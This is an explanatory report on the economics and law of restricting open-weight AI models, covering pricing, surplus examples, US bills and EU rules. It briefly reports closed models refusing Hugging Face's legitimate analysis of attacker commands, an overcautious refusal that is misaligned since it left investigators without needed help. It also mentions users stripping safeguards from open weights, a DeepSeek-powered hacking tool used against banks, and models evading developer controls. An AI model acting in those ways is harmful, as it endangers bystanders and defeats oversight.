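# Who gains and loses from restricting the release of open-weight AI models

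## Open-weight models and how gains and losses are counted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known AI products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model as a service. Whether governments should limit the publication or use of open weights is partly a question of safety and partly one of money, because any limit changes what each company can sell and at what price.

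The question became pressing in 2026. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and that summer one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came close to the best American systems at a much lower price. American companies were already adopting such models. In July parts of the Trump administration revived the idea of barring them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By mid-November the administration had taken no action against the Chinese developers themselves. It was discussing a milder rule requiring American firms to disclose their use of Chinese models, which Reuters describes in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Opponents of restriction say that open weights keep the gains from AI "broadly shared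 rather than concentrated in a few hands", in the words of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies. Testing that claim requires counting gains and losses, and the count depends on what exactly a developer gives away when it publishes weights.

### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and predicts the text that should come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to each weight to improve the predictions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The largest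 models need specialised machines, but some small ones run on a personal device.

A customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers, but never receives the weights. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban users, and change or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that copies spread beyond anyone's monitoring and that users can often remove the safeguards.

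In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own systems when closed models refused to examine the attacker's commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours rather than the usual days. Sensitive data also stayed on the company's own systems, a benefit that a comparison of prices does not capture.

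Open-weight is a weaker standard than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires developers of open-source AI to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The OSPO Alliance (2025) lists Pythia and OLMo, two models from research groups, as examples that qualify, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as examples that do not. The missing data and code matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but they matter less to the price of AI. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) treats open-weight models as open because anyone can use them for free, which pushes down what other suppliers can charge.

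Some open-weight models are free of charge only within limits set by their licences. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Llama's licence also has a restrictive commercial clause.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular set of data to suit it to a particular job. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, and Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face's public library. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires only the teacher's outputs, so closed models can be distilled too. In July 2026 the administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new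 AI line on China* (2026). If the accusation is right, a closed developer paid for some of the value that users now get from an open model, though how much is unclear. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as doubting that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance.

### How each kind of developer earns money

Closed developers sell access by subscription or by the token (a word or part of one). Nagle and Yue record that in November 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens a customer sent to its GPT-5 model and $10 per million tokens the model produced. That price has to cover the cost of developing the model as well as the electricity and chips needed to run it. A 2024 US government report, NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, compares AI models with books and television shows, which cost a lot to make and very little to copy. It puts the cost of training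 OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million, which a developer could not recover by charging only enough to cover its running costs.

A company that releases an open model cannot charge much for the model itself, because other companies can run the same file and charge less. Hosts such as Together AI and Groq run open models and compete on speed and price. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers with many models, Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost on average six times as much as open ones in 2025. Closed models nevertheless accounted for 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue. These shares are approximate, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the total market and its records exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines. The shares are also becoming out of date, since the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were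 all Chinese.

The price gap varies a lot from model to model. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which keeps quality roughly equal. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are calculated from advertised prices, and a host's real costs may differ.

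Developers usually give a model away because they sell something else that becomes more valuable when models are cheap. Economists call such a product a complement. Alibaba's free Qwen models draw customers to its cloud service, Sharma writes, and Nvidia, which also publishes models, wants to sell chips. Meta has an advertising business to support. Moonshot offers Kimi K3 as a free download but also sells access to it on its own computers, and its revenue from this has reportedly tripled since the release. Reputation is another motive. Zixuan Li, director of product at the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that openness is necessary for now if people abroad are to use the company's models at all. Smaller firms charge for adapting models to a customer's needs, for hosting, and for software agents that carry out tasks, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American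 AI leadership* (2026).

It is far from certain that this pays for frontier training. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors are less attracted to a product whose core is free. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committee is a critic of these companies, but to the extent that its claim is true, Chinese investors and taxpayers are paying part of American companies' AI bills, which is awkward for the committee's side of the argument.

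### The parties

A restriction on open weights touches at least eight groups.

| Party | Examples | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of closed developers | Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue from access, which cheap rivals can undercut |
| Shareholders of open developers | Investors in Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Mistral | Revenue from whatever the free model helps to sell |
| Shareholders of makers of complements | Investors in Nvidia and in cloud companies | Demand for chips and computing |
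| Hosts | Together AI, Groq | Fees for running models that others trained |
| Employees of all these companies | Engineers, sales staff | Jobs, pay and often shares |
| Deployers | Airbnb, DoorDash, Anysphere | The cost of the model inside their products, and control over it |
| End users | A traveller asking Airbnb for help | Price, quality and choice |
| People who use no AI | The customer of a bank that hackers attack | Harm from misuse |

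The deployers in the table are the three companies that the House committees investigated. Airbnb runs a customer-service agent on Qwen. DoorDash uses Kimi for some tasks in an internal system. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Most of these companies' customers don't know which model they are using.

People in the last group can lose from AI even if they have no dealings with it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank's customers bear some of the risk of such an attack, and no price they pay reflects that risk.

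Some companies fit in more than one row. Alibaba develops open models and sells cloud computing. Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud and also rents out computing for open ones. When Meta released an open model in 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson said that offering developers a choice would help make Microsoft the "go-to cloud platform" for AI work.

One person can also gain in some ways and lose in others. An engineer at a closed developer might own shares in her employer, have a pension fund that holds Nvidia, pay for a programming tool built on an open model, and keep her savings in a bank. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban on open weights adds $20,000 to the value of her shares, takes $1,000 off her pension, costs her $200 a year in higher subscription fees, and makes it slightly less likely that someone empties her account. She gains far more than she loses.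 Her neighbour, who has the subscription and the bank account but no shares, gets only the higher fees and the extra safety. It is therefore not enough to ask whether "workers" or "the public" gain, because the result for each person depends on how much of each thing they hold.

### Transfers and net losses

This report counts gains and losses mainly with four terms from economics, the first three of which are related. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid $20 for an umbrella and gets one for $8 has a surplus of $12. Rent is profit above what it takes to keep a supplier in the market, such as the extra that an airport's only coffee stand can charge because the airport allows no others. Deadweight loss is value that one person loses and nobody else gains. If a $10 toll on an empty bridge deters a driver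 who would have gained $6 from the trip, the driver loses that $6 and the toll collector gets nothing.

A small example shows them together. Three shops each want a model to answer customers' emails for a month. The service is worth $10 to the first shop, $7 to the second and $3 to the third. Running the model costs $1 per shop, and competition among several hosts of the same open model keeps the price at $1, so all three shops buy. A ban then removes the open model and leaves one closed developer, whose model is equally good and costs the same to run. The developer charges $6, so the third shop stops buying.

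| | Open model at $1 | Closed model only, at $6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | $9 + $6 + $2 = $17 | $4 + $1 = $5 | −$12 |
| Seller's profit | $0 | $5 + $5 = $10 | +$10 |
| Total | $17 | $15 | −$2 |

The shops lose $12, of which $10 is a transfer to the closed developer's owners. The other $2 is deadweight loss, a benefit that the third shop would have had and that nobody now receives. The ban will seem a minor mistake to someone who cares only about the total, but the $10 transfer will matter more to someone who cares about who holds the money.

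Real cases differ from this example in ways that change the answer. The whole $10 is rent only if the developer would have stayed in business without it. If the developer needs $4 of it to train its next model, the rent is $6. Because training is so expensive, people disagree in good faith about how much to count as rent. If the closed model costs $3 to run instead of $1, the developer's profit falls to $6 and another $4 is spent on computing that the open model did not need, which is a net loss and not a transfer. The answer also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If a Chinese state fund was covering part of the hosts' costs, the end of that subsidy is a loss when only Americans are counted, but not when everyone in the world is.

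A ban can also affect people outside the market. Suppose criminals' use of the open model does $5 of damage to bystanders, and the ban prevents it. The total now rises by $3, because the bystanders' $5 gain exceeds the $2 deadweight loss. The shops are still $12 worse off and the developer is still $10 better off. A restriction can therefore benefit society as a whole while giving one company a windfall, so the windfall does not refute the safety case.

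The fourth term, incidence, refers to who ends up bearing a cost or receiving a gain, regardless of which party the law addresses. When a city taxes taxi companies, for example, passengers pay some of the tax through higher fares. Airbnb says that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved service providers based in the United States, so a rule against hosting Qwen would bind those providers, not Airbnb, and they would lose Airbnb's business. Airbnb would then have to pay for another model or do without, and the cost could fall on guests through higher fees, on property owners through higher commissions, or on shareholders through lower profits. Since the company also says that its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models, the cost would probably be small. How such a cost is divided depends mostly on who can go elsewhere. Guests who can book other places will not accept much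 of an increase, so the largest share falls on whoever has the fewest alternatives.

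## The kinds of restriction and whom each one binds

How lawmakers write a rule against Qwen would partly determine whether Airbnb's guests, shareholders or suppliers pay for it. A government can forbid companies to run the model, require the developer to get permission before publishing it, or allow publication but let victims sue. Five kinds of rule have appeared in law or in serious proposals since 2025. The table adds a sixth row for a developer's decision to keep its weights private, which is not a legal restriction but also keeps an open model off the market.

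| Kind | Who must comply | Who can avoid it | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use or hosting of foreign open weights | Deployers and hosts in the country | Businesses abroad, and private users who are hard to detect | Using them in business becomes illegal |
| Licence or approval before release | Developers | Foreign developers with no business in the country | Remain usable |
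| Mandatory testing above a threshold | Developers of models above the threshold | Developers just below it, and foreign developers out of reach | Remain usable |
| Liability for what others do with the weights | Developers, and perhaps whoever modified the model | Developers with few assets that a court can seize | Remain usable, but can lead to new lawsuits |
| Export controls | Anyone who gives foreigners the weights or access to them | Foreign developers, and publishers if the law exempts published material | Copies abroad stay there |
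| The developer's own decision not to publish | Nobody else | Every other developer | Remain usable |

### Bans on use and hosting

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered the strictest of these rules, a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that most of the AI industry opposed this attempt to ban or limit open-weight models. The administration has apparently paused the plan while it discusses the milder disclosure rule.

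Of these rules, only a ban on use makes it illegal for a company to keep running a model it already has. If Congress banned only new Chinese releases, Anysphere could indefinitely keep using the copy of Kimi that its Composer 2 model is built on. Under a ban on use, it would have to withdraw Composer 2 or rebuild it on another model, and would lose what it had spent on fine-tuning.

It is hard to define a Chinese model for this purpose. A ban that named only the Qwen files Alibaba released would be easy to avoid, because a company could download one of Qwen's many derivatives under a different name. A ban that also covered every derivative would force companies to find out which models theirs were built from, which is difficult when the maker of a derivative has not disclosed it.

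The policy would not bind foreign competitors. A travel site in London could keep running its customer service on Qwen while Airbnb looked for a replacement. Moonshot and Alibaba, the targets of the policy, would not have to do anything. They would lose only whatever they earn from American customers.

### Approval and testing before release

A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. A testing rule requires someone to examine the model first, but the developer can then release it unless an official with the power to block the release does so. If officials take six months to answer, a developer must wait that long under a licensing rule, but under a testing rule it can publish once the tests are finished.

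The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill proposed in Congress in September 2025, is an early example of the testing approach. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests within 90 days, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The programme would also develop options for government oversight in case AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arrive. One option listed in the text on congress.wiki is "potential nationalization", which would shift profits from investors to the government.

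Lawmakers often limit testing rules to large models and measure size by the computing used in training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, but only about an eighth of the 10²⁶ in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress. Computing is a rough guide to danger, because developers learn to get the same capability from less of it. The bill's July 2026 text requires officials to consider such advances when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it.

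Approval and testing rules bind the developer. But a foreign developer with no offices or customers in the country can publish its weights online without approval, and domestic businesses can download them unless a separate rule forbids it. An approval rule without a use ban could therefore delay American open models while Chinese ones stayed free to download. Closed developers would gain little, since most of their cheap competition would remain. The main losers would be American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia, and customers who want an open model but can't use a Chinese one.

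### Liability

Under a liability rule, a developer may publish a model without permission, but people the model harms can sue for damages. Much then depends on who is responsible for harm done with copies of the model. If a criminal downloads a version whose safeguards someone else has removed and uses it to rob a bank, a court could hold the criminal, the person who modified the model, or the original developer responsible.

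The original developer probably has the most money and the least ability to prevent the robbery. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to $1 billion of damage, which its developer would have to pay for. The expected cost is $1 million a year. A closed developer with a million subscribers can recover this by adding $1 to each annual subscription, and it can reduce the risk by banning suspicious users. A developer that gives its weights away has no subscription price to raise. It also can't withdraw the model after the first lawsuit, so copies it published years ago can still lead to new claims. Some developers would buy insurance and others would stop publishing. A developer with no assets that an American court could seize might ignore the rule.

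Liability also depends on the standard of fault. Under strict liability a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, while under a duty of care it generally pays only if it was careless. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. A duty of care would be easier on open developers than strict liability, because they could defend themselves by showing that they had tested a model properly before release.

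### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Publishing weights on the open internet makes them available to foreigners everywhere, so a rule that required a licence for each foreign recipient would amount to a ban on publication unless it exempted published material.

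The first American export rule on model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, exempted published weights. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a better one. The direct burden therefore fell on closed developers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

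In 2026 the department applied export law to access to a closed model, as well as to the file itself. On June 12 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If 40% of a service's revenue comes from foreigners and the company can't tell who they are, an order that covers only foreigners costs it all of that service's revenue while the service is off.

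Restrictions on AI models do not always favour closed developers. A closed model is in some ways easier to restrict, because its developer controls access and can turn it off the day it receives an order. If Anthropic had already published Fable's weights, the same order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but existing copies would have kept working. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

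### A developer's own decision

Masnick notes that Anthropic has so far released no open-weight models. A developer that makes this choice gives up any sales a free model would have helped it make, but it does not bind anyone else. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions of Qwen, its customers could keep the versions they have, and Moonshot and Z.ai could continue releasing their own models. Competition from those models would still hold prices down. A law stops every developer it covers at once, so it can create economic rent for the remaining suppliers.

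A conditional licence like Kimi K3's is a compromise that keeps the model free for small users while giving Moonshot a claim on large hosts' profits.

### The American bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on advanced AI models. An executive order that President Trump signed around the start of June set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reviews may be less voluntary than they sound, since *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the licensing system in one new bill would in effect formalize what the administration already does. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

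Three bills and a draft from Anthropic are competing proposals to replace this arrangement. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. On December 2, two Democrats and a Republican in the House released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925 and dates to July 23. Anthropic's draft became public in October, when Politico obtained it.

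| Proposal | Who examines the model | What it means for a developer that wants to publish weights |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Must undergo tests and meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Faces no binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
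| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Can publish unless the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

#### SAFE and its critics

Critics of SAFE claim that it would make developers ask permission to publish weights and make them liable for versions that other people modify. The first claim better describes MONITOR, which requires approval before the release of any advanced model. SAFE is formally milder. According to Hashim and colleagues, government staff would test a model before the company used it internally or released it, the model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, stresses a narrower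 "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

For a frontier company, SAFE may differ little from a licence in practice. The company could not lawfully publish an untested model, and it would have to meet the government's standards. But if a model met them and the Secretary did nothing, the company would not need to wait for approval. SAFE applies to frontier models, so the claim would also be wrong about a small open model that runs on a laptop.

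The second claim is harder to judge. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer without being told to. It fits less well when a criminal orders a modified model to break in, since the criminal intends the action. It is unclear whether the rule covers a modified model that causes harm by accident. The victim's lawyer would argue that it is still the developer's model, and the developer would answer that someone else changed it. Anyone considering publishing weights would have to plan for the possibility of losing that argument. So the critics are right that open developers face a real risk, but liability for every misuse of published weights would go well beyond the rule that Hashim and colleagues describe.

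The timing of a restriction matters more for open models than for closed ones. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If a developer released a closed model during those 18 months, it would still control the model when the rules took effect, whereas other people would already have copies of any published weights. An open developer would therefore have a reason to release early.

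#### FRONTIER in detail

The July text of the FRONTIER bill would restrict open weights, though it hardly mentions them. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", which covers publishing the weights. Releasing the weights of a previously closed model can also count as a "substantial modification" if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report on the capabilities, intended uses and risks of each new or substantially modified model, before or when it released the model. A company that sold a closed model for a year and then published the weights might therefore need a second report.

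According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), heavier duties depend on the developer's finances over the previous 36 months. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would have to publish a safety framework and pay for annual audits. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

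The revenue test would help a stand-alone company that gives its models away. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned $40 million would have to submit only the basic reports, while a closed competitor that spent the same and earned $60 million would need the framework and the audits. Alibaba would not benefit in the same way, because the bill adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk partly as the risk of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in damage to property, and it excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property. If an AI-driven cyberattack wiped billions off the victim's market value, that loss would not count towards the threshold. Another test in the bill is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Those benefits arguably include lower prices for users, which could count in favour of an open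 release.

The July text is less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. Under it, a model's computing total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. On one reading, any company that lightly fine-tuned and deployed a very large open model, even a software firm with fifty employees, would become a frontier developer and have to file its own reports. On another, only the company that carried out the original training would count.

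The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a frontier developer's development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million for a single violation that lasted the full term of a provisional order. Temporary orders suit a service that the developer can switch off and on. An order issued before publication would delay an open developer's release. After publication, the developer could stop distributing the file, but the order would not bind hosts and users who already had copies, unless they were frontier developers themselves.

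The July bill would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for the most advanced models. The December revision would let stronger state laws stand, as would SAFE and MONITOR. Under any of the three, a developer that publishes weights may have to meet the strictest state's requirements, since it can't keep a downloadable file out of one state.

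#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal would make it harder for the government to block a model. The government could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To block the model, the government would have to prove its case in court.

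Anthropic's draft bill would be the least restrictive of the four proposals for most open developers, even though Anthropic publishes no weights. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft.

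### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, only have to do the last two.

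A model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model, whether or not the weights are public. The strongest open models are the most likely to lose the exemption, and they also compete most directly with closed models.

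Licences do not qualify under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines if they limit use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3's condition for large hosts would probably disqualify its licence.

The guidelines also cover modified versions, the main worry of SAFE's critics. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and those obligations cover only its own changes. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a European business can usually adapt an open model without taking on a developer's obligations.

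## What users lose when an open alternative is removed

A rule that takes an open model off the market hurts its users, who must pay more for something else or do without. It can also hurt people who have never used an open model, because competition from the open model was holding down the price they pay for a closed one. Businesses spend most of their AI model money on closed models, so even a small rise in closed-model prices could cost users more in total than the open model's users lose directly.

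### How an open model limits a closed model's price

Suppose a law firm pays a host $1 per contract for summaries written by an open model. A closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the firm $1 of a lawyer's time per contract. The firm will therefore pay up to $2 per contract for the closed model. The most a closed developer can charge a buyer is the price of the open model plus what the buyer thinks the closed model's advantages are worth. Those advantages can include accuracy, speed, a contract with a large company, and not having to rebuild software around a different model.

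Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open models to generic drugs, which push drug companies to cut the prices of older treatments and seek profits in newer ones. The argument draws on the theory of contestable markets, in which a firm with few rivals still keeps its price low because its customers could easily leave. Alderson admits that the theory fits only loosely. It assumes that rivals can enter at almost no unrecoverable cost, but training a frontier model is very expensive. Once somebody has published the weights, however, a host can enter the market without training anything, so the threat of competition lasts until the model is out of date.

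A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose buyers want 100 − 10p units of AI service a month at a price of p dollars per unit, so they buy 80 units at $2 and none at $10. Each unit costs $1 to run on either model, and hosts sell the open model at that cost. Every buyer values the closed model's advantages at $1 per unit. The only closed developer therefore charges $2, or slightly less, and sells 80 units. Its profit is $80, and consumer surplus is the triangle under the demand line, ½ × 80 × (10 − 2) = $320.

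Now the government bans the open model, so the developer can choose any price. Its profit is (p − 1)(100 − 10p), which is highest at p = $5.50, where it sells 45 units. Consumer surplus falls to ½ × 45 × 4.5 = $101.25, so users lose $218.75. The developer's profit rises by $122.50 to $202.50. The remaining $96.25 of the users' loss is deadweight loss.

Most of the users' loss, $157.50, comes from paying $3.50 more for each of the 45 units they still buy. They lose another $61.25 on the 35 units they no longer buy. The developer also loses the $35 it used to earn on those 35 units, so it gains less than the extra money it collects from the customers who stay.

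Nobody in this example was using the open model when the ban began, so the entire loss falls on the closed developer's customers, who might have expected a ban on open models not to affect them.

The result depends heavily on the number of closed developers. The standard model for a market with a few large sellers is Cournot competition, in which each seller chooses how much to supply, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase the total. For AI, the quantity could be the computing capacity each developer sets aside for customers. With n identical sellers and the demand above, the price without an open model is (10 + n)/(n + 1).

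| After the ban | Price | Users lose | Sellers gain | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closed seller | $5.50 | $218.75 | $122.50 | $96.25 |
| Two closed sellers | $4.00 | $140.00 | $100.00 | $40.00 |
| Three closed sellers | $3.25 | $92.19 | $71.88 | $20.31 |
| Eight closed sellers | $2.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One closed seller and a weaker open model | $3.00 | $75.00 | $60.00 | $15.00 |

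With eight sellers, competition already brings the price down to $2, so the ban changes nothing. If identical closed developers competed on price instead of quantity, two would be enough to bring the price down to cost.

The last row of the table is closer to the ban the Trump administration considered, which would have covered only Chinese models. American open models would have remained, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. If buyers think the closed model is worth $2 more than the best of these, the price can rise only to $3. Users then lose about a third as much as they would if every open model disappeared.

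How much users lose also depends on the quality of the banned model. If the closed model's advantages were worth $4.50 or more, the developer would already be charging $5.50, and the open model would not be lowering the price. If the closed model had no advantages, the open model would hold the price at $1, and removing it would cost users $303.75. Users therefore lose most when the banned model is nearly as good as the closed ones. Such models are also the most likely to worry governments, since much of a model's danger comes from its capability.

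### Whether closed developers would raise their prices

The actual market has few closed developers. In September 2026, Anthropic had 55% of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Economists often convert such shares into an equivalent number of equal-sized sellers by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares. Here that number is about two and a half, between the second and third rows of the table. Menlo invests in Anthropic, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the market's concentration.

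But closed developers also compete with each other. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives the cost of running several models through the same set of tests. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than Anthropic's Fable 5. Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, cost $640, less than the open GLM-5.2 at $712. Grok is somewhat less capable than the best models, but a customer who lost access to GLM would still have at least one cheap closed model to turn to.

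There is good evidence that open models sell at close to cost. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. More sellers do not lower prices if the developer controls them all. Five outlets offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

The evidence that closed developers lower their prices in response to open models is weaker. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a finding that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace move with their relative price and capability, so at least some buyers switch. Nagle and Yue think open models probably restrain closed prices. Yet prices within each family of models barely moved during the five months they studied, even as strong open models came out. Perhaps closed developers respond by releasing cheaper new models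 without changing the prices of old ones, or perhaps their customers value the advantages of closed models so highly that open models rarely limit what developers can charge. Developers may also set prices to drive rivals out or keep them from entering.

### The $24.8 billion that users did not save

Nagle and Yue produced the most widely quoted estimate of what open models are worth. They collected daily prices and token counts for every model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them to scores on tests of science, programming and conversation. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens even though they cost six times as much as open ones. (A different average, covering only the summer, puts closed models at $1.86 per million tokens and open models at $0.23, an eightfold difference.) Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level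 science. They were also catching up faster, taking 27 weeks on average to match the best closed score in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks a year later.

Many customers paid more for a model that scored worse. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA, by 0.75 to 0.67, and on a programming test, by 0.52 to 0.46. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Across all models, customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores. This correlation could reflect anything from brand loyalty to better customer support.

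To put a value on the pattern, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and did better on the tests than each closed model in each week of the summer. Where one existed, they calculated what customers would have saved by moving all of the closed model's traffic to it. The median saving was 70.6% of customers' total spending on OpenRouter. They then applied that percentage to the whole market for direct access to models, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025, and got a saving of $24.8 billion. Other ways of choosing the replacement and measuring the market gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

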